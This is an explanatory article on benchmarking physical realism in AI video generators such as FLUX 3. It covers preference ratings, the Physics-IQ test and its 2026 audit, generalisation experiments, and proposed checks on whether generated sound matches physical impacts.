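Sound also makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a vote on a clip with a soundtrack reflects both the pictures and the audio. In the same June figures, HappyHorse 1.0 and Seedance 2.0 were tied at 1,211 points with sound. Without sound, HappyHorse led by 84 points, which implies that it would win about 62 per cent of votes between the two. Raters apparently preferred HappyHorse's pictures, but Seedance's audio made up the difference. A win for FLUX 3 in a test with sound could likewise come mostly from its audio.

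Ratings by subject would be more useful than an overall score. Artificial Analysis now labels its video prompts by the ability they test, including physics, lettering and lip synchronisation, and plans separate rankings for categories with enough votes. If FLUX 3 has learned unusually well how objects behave, it should rank higher on the physics prompts than it does overall. General polish should help the model in every category, so it would affect this comparison less, although raters may still prefer one video of a collision to another because it is better lit.

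Preference votes could test joint training directly if the models being compared differed only in whether they were trained jointly. Wu and colleagues' silent comparison came close to this, but it was too small to detect anything except a large effect. A test needs about 4,900 independent votes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true preference of 52 per cent. Artificial Analysis had already collected more votes than that for FLUX 3 Max alone.

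## Tests of physical realism

Tests of physical realism use a standard that doesn't depend on taste. When people vote between two clips, they may well prefer a ball that falls slightly too slowly in beautiful light to one that falls correctly. Some researchers test a model by filming a real event, showing the model how it begins, and comparing the model's continuation with the rest of the film. Others check a generated clip against a physical law, which doesn't require real footage. If a ball dropped from 1 metre bounces back to 1.2 metres, it has gained 20 per cent in energy without a source, so the clip must be wrong. Both methods are directly relevant to the phrase "real world models", because a model of the world has to make correct predictions about it.

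FLUX 3 reportedly took first place in October 2026 on Physics-IQ, the best-known test based on real recordings. The scoring method matters for interpreting this result, because details such as the wording of a prompt can change a score by more than the gap between two models.

### How Physics-IQ works

Motamed, Culp and colleagues, most of whom were working at Google DeepMind, introduced the test in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 experiments with solid objects, liquids, light, heat and magnets. Fixed cameras recorded each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. In one experiment, a row of dominoes topples towards a rubber duck that stands in the middle of the row and interrupts the chain. In another, a kettlebell drops onto a pillow, and in a third, a piece of paper does.

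A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that opening if it can't take video as input. Most models also receive a written description that doesn't give away the outcome. The model then generates the next five seconds. The researchers chose by hand where each opening ends. In a domino experiment, for example, it ends when the first domino has tipped but not yet touched the second.

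A program then finds the pixels that change from frame to frame, which shows where something is moving, and compares the real and generated videos in four ways:

- Spatial overlap compares the places where anything moved at any time.
- Spatiotemporal overlap compares the movement frame by frame, so the timing has to be right too.
- Weighted spatial overlap also counts how much movement there was in each place. This separates a pendulum, which keeps crossing the same area, from a ball that rolls through once.
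- Mean squared error compares the pixel values themselves, so it also penalises an object that changes colour.

Overlap is the area with movement in both videos divided by the area with movement in either. Suppose the real ball crosses 100 small squares of the picture, the generated ball crosses 80, and 60 squares are common to both paths. The overlap is 60 / (100 + 80 - 60) = 0.5.

Two real takes of the same experiment don't overlap fully, because small differences in friction or in how an object is released change the result. In the original paper, the average spatial overlap between takes was 0.678. The score is therefore the average of the model's three overlaps, each divided by the overlap between real takes, minus the extra pixel error. A score of 100 per cent means the generated videos match the recordings about as well as a second real take would.

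The highest score in June 2026 was 62.6, according to Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, an audit of the test. With their rounded figures, the calculation is

(0.439/0.664 + 0.339/0.532 + 0.339/0.569) / 3 - (0.005 - 0.002) = 0.628

or 62.8 per cent, close to the published score. The pixel error takes away only 0.3 points, so almost everything depends on where and when things move.

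### The first scores

The scores in early 2025 were low. The best result was 29.5, by Google's VideoPoet with three seconds of video as input. OpenAI's original Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. Motamed and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick the generated one. It was right 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and 86.9 per cent of the time for one version of Google's Lumiere.

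The researchers concluded that visual realism and physical understanding are unrelated. Their data can't fully support this, because with eight entries a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a weaker one. Sora's result does show that a model can make convincing videos and still score badly.

Some errors seem to come from associations in the training data. When a burning match was about to go out in a glass of water, Runway's Gen 3 added a candle, which the match lit. In an early trial, Lumiere was given a video of a red pool table and immediately turned the table green. Matches often appear with candles, and most pool tables are green, so both models seem to have relied on association rather than cause and effect.

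But Sora's score was also low partly because it often moved the camera or cut to another view despite instructions not to, which has little to do with physics. When the camera moves, nearly every pixel changes, so if the real movement covers 5 per cent of the picture, the spatial overlap can be no higher than about 0.05, even if the ball falls perfectly. Motamed and colleagues expected Sora's score to rise substantially if a later version kept the camera still.

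### Starting from a clip or a picture

The public page for Google DeepMind's *Physics-IQ* test shows how much the input matters. In November 2025, it listed four results for Magi-1, an openly available video generator.

| Method | One image as input | Video as input |
|---|---|---|
| Magi-1 alone | 30.2 | 56.0 |
| Magi-1, with V-JEPA 2 choosing among several attempts | 36.9 | 62.6 |

A single picture doesn't show speed. Suppose it shows a ball in the air, 1 metre above the floor. If the ball is starting to fall from rest, it will land after 0.45 seconds. If it is moving upwards at 3 metres per second, it will land after 0.85 seconds. Even a model that has learned the laws of motion perfectly can't predict which will happen from the picture alone, but a few earlier frames would be enough.

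In the second row, V-JEPA 2 served only to pick the best of Magi-1's continuations. V-JEPA 2 predicts features instead of pixels, as LeCun recommends, and doesn't generate video. Its selections raised the score by more than 6 points without any change to Magi-1. Magi-1 could evidently produce more accurate continuations than it usually did, and V-JEPA 2 could identify some of them.

FLUX 3 can start from an image or a clip, so its first place is most informative when it is compared with models given the same input and number of attempts. Its score must be above the June record of 62.6 if it leads the whole table, but could be much lower if it leads only among models that start from one image, for which the best result in November 2025 was 36.9. Like the preference rankings, the Physics-IQ table compares finished products, so it can't show whether FLUX 3's accuracy comes from joint training.

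### The audit of 2026

Rädsch and colleagues, including two of the test's creators as advisers, looked for ways a score could reflect something other than physics. They found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 videos that models have to continue. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed, so it was reasonable to predict that the ball would stop before reaching the duck. In 59 recordings they found movement that wasn't part of the experiment, such as a rotating piece of equipment.

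They rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement from the comparison and changed the formula. The new score gives every video equal weight and makes pixel error a quarter of the total. In the example above, the pixel error was 0.005, compared with 0.002 between real takes, and this lowered the old score by 0.3 points out of 100. Under the new formula, a single video with the same errors would get 0.002/0.005, or 40 per cent, of the 25 points for pixel accuracy, and lose the other 15.

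The researchers then tested six models under the old and the new rules, each starting from one image. The scores are averages over four runs.

| Model | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. The scores in the two columns can't be compared directly because the new formula gives the same videos higher scores. The change in ranking matters more. Most of it comes from the prompts and the stray movement, since the formula alone didn't change the ranking.

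Sora 2 gained the most. With the original recordings and formula, better prompts alone raised its score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the model moved the camera less. The model itself was the same, so the original score had badly understated what it could do.

Sora 2's score also changed over time. With the original prompts, it scored 42.8 in October 2025, shortly after its release, 13.5 in December and 12.7 the following April. The first two figures come from single runs, but repeated runs in April differed by only about a point, so chance probably doesn't explain a drop of about 30 points. OpenAI may have changed the model or the way it runs, but customers who use a model through a company's servers can't check. The same problem applies to FLUX 3 Video, which Black Forest Labs says it improved between the July launch and the August release. Scores for such models may therefore apply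 only to the date of the test.

FLUX 3 might also score higher with the revised prompts because they describe a fixed camera in positive terms, whereas the original descriptions end with "no camera movement". Many generators handle negative instructions poorly, and Rädsch and colleagues cite Black Forest Labs' own guide as one that advises against them.

Developers can also have a language model expand the prompts before the video model receives them, as NVIDIA did for its official Cosmos 3 entry. The language model may predict what will happen and include it in the prompt, so that the video model only has to illustrate the answer. In a separate trial of the revised test, however, expanding the prompts with Claude Opus 4.8 raised Cosmos 3 Nano's score by only about one point. That is within the model's usual variation between runs, so a narrow lead on Physics-IQ needs to be confirmed over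 several runs.

### Physics as raters see it

In Artificial Analysis's text-to-video test, FLUX 3 Max scored highest of all models on physics and was furthest behind on camera control and human anatomy. Like the overall ranking, the physics score comes from people's votes between pairs of clips, not from any measurement. The clips for this score were made from physics prompts.

General polish doesn't easily explain why a model would lead on physics but trail on anatomy, so the result fits the idea that FLUX 3 is unusually good at showing how objects behave. The lead could also come from fal's post-training, but the backbone is a more likely source if the ordinary FLUX 3 also does better on physics than on other subjects. The physics score is also less certain than the overall score because it is based on fewer votes. FLUX 3 Max's overall image-to-video score has a margin of error of about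 15 points on either side. If only one vote in ten concerned physics, the margin for that category would be about 47 points, more than enough to change the order of closely matched models.

The low result on anatomy raises doubts about the company's larger claim. Black Forest Labs says a model has to learn "how objects hold together", and human bodies are among the objects that appear most often in video. A model that has learned this in general should show elbows bending the right way. However, raters may miss an object falling at the wrong speed, while they notice a wrongly bent elbow at once. If gravity in a clip were 20 per cent too weak, a ball would take 0.50 seconds to fall 1 metre instead of 0.45, a difference of little more than one frame at 24 frames per second. Part of the gap between FLUX 3 Max's physics and anatomy results may therefore come from how strictly people judge each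 subject.

### Learning rules or copying examples

A model can predict an event correctly because it has learned a general rule, or because it has seen many similar events. Bingyi Kang and colleagues tried to distinguish the two in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024). They trained video generators on simulated shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. Because they had written the simulation, they knew the exact outcome of every scene and could control what the models saw in training.

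With more data and parameters, the models became almost perfectly accurate within the range of speeds and sizes in the training data. They also got better at new combinations of familiar objects and events as the training set covered more combinations. They failed outside the training range, and more data of the same kind didn't help. A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the closest training example instead of applying a law.

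They also found that colour had the most influence on which training examples a model imitated, followed by size, speed and shape. When a model had trained on red balls and blue squares, a blue ball could turn into a blue square partway through the video.

The experiment is two years old, and the models were tiny compared with FLUX 3. They were also trained only on simple shapes, so their data could not show that colour rarely affects motion. FLUX 3's training footage covers a vast range of objects and speeds, which leaves far fewer everyday events outside it. But the result on new combinations suggests that this breadth could be enough for high scores. A model trained on enough falling objects, and enough objects of each kind, may predict most ordinary scenes well without learning a general law of motion.

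Motamed and colleagues chose unusual scenes partly for this reason, because few training videos are likely to show a duck among dominoes. Their related scenes also come close to the test that a world model in LeCun's sense would need, which is whether the prediction changes correctly when one thing in the scene changes. A model should show the whole row falling when there is no duck and only part of it falling when there is one. The overall score doesn't measure this separately, because it averages accuracy across all the videos. Researchers could instead measure whether the difference between two generated videos matches the difference between the two real ones. Even that would only partly answer the question for the pillow scenes, because a kettlebell looks heavy and a piece of paper looks light. Google DeepMind has also made the recordings public, so newer models may have been trained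 on these scenes.

More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. *Morpheus*, a benchmark from 2025, checks whether the motion in a generated video conserves quantities such as energy and angular momentum. Rädsch and colleagues note that this works only for objects whose path a program can follow, which rules out splashes and most other fluid motion. *Apple-π*, a benchmark from July 2026, found that video models are weak at problems that involve several laws in turn. A simple case would be a ball that rolls down a ramp and then hits a block, because the ball's speed at the bottom determines what happens to the block. *Apple-π* also found a persistent gap between simulated and real scenes, which is a reason for caution in applying the exact results of Kang and colleagues to real video.

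In October 2026, the company Einsia AI released another physics exam for world models, with scenes such as a falling ball, a beam of light hitting a mirror, and a block of floating ice that melts with a stone inside it. The best model scored only 57 points, according to 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026). The ice scene is a good test because the water level falls when the ice melts, while someone who knows only that melting ice adds water to a glass would probably predict that it rises. The level falls because the stone displaces its weight in water while it is frozen into the floating ice, but only its volume once it sinks, which is less.

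### Whether the sound matches the impact

Physics-IQ scores depend only on pixels, so FLUX 3's first place doesn't show whether the model matches sounds to events. This was a central point of the launch announcement, in which Black Forest Labs wrote that "the sound has to match the impact".

This is measurable. Take a bouncing ball. If T is the time between two thuds, the ball spends half of T rising and half falling, so it reaches a height of

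h = gT² / 8

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. If the thuds are 0.6 seconds apart, the ball must have risen 44 centimetres. A bounce of 20 centimetres takes only 0.40 seconds. A clip could therefore have a thud at the exact moment of every visible contact and still be physically wrong, because the ball rises 20 centimetres while the thuds come 0.6 seconds apart. Ordinary tests of synchronisation would miss this.

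Loudness provides a second check. A ball dropped from twice the height hits the floor with twice the energy. If the same fraction of that energy becomes sound, the impact should be about 3 decibels louder. A researcher could generate both drops many times and check whether the average difference is close to 3 decibels, without a recording of the particular ball.

*PhyAVBench*, a benchmark for models that generate video with sound, uses comparisons of this type. Its prompts come in pairs that differ in one physical condition, and the test measures whether the generated sound changes as real sound would. It is unclear whether anyone has tested FLUX 3 on it or a similar benchmark. A good result would show that FLUX 3 can derive the right sound from a described scene, which is the easier direction according to the company.

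Predicting the picture from the sound is harder, but it can be tested because FLUX 3 can continue a clip from its existing picture and sound. Researchers could film the steel and plastic balls that look alike, and prepare two versions of the same opening second, one with the deep thud of steel and one with the tap of hollow plastic. In both, the ball is rolling towards a bottle. If FLUX 3 has learned how the sound of an impact relates to weight, the bottle should fall over more often after the thud. If it falls equally often in both cases, the model is not using the only clue to the ball's weight.
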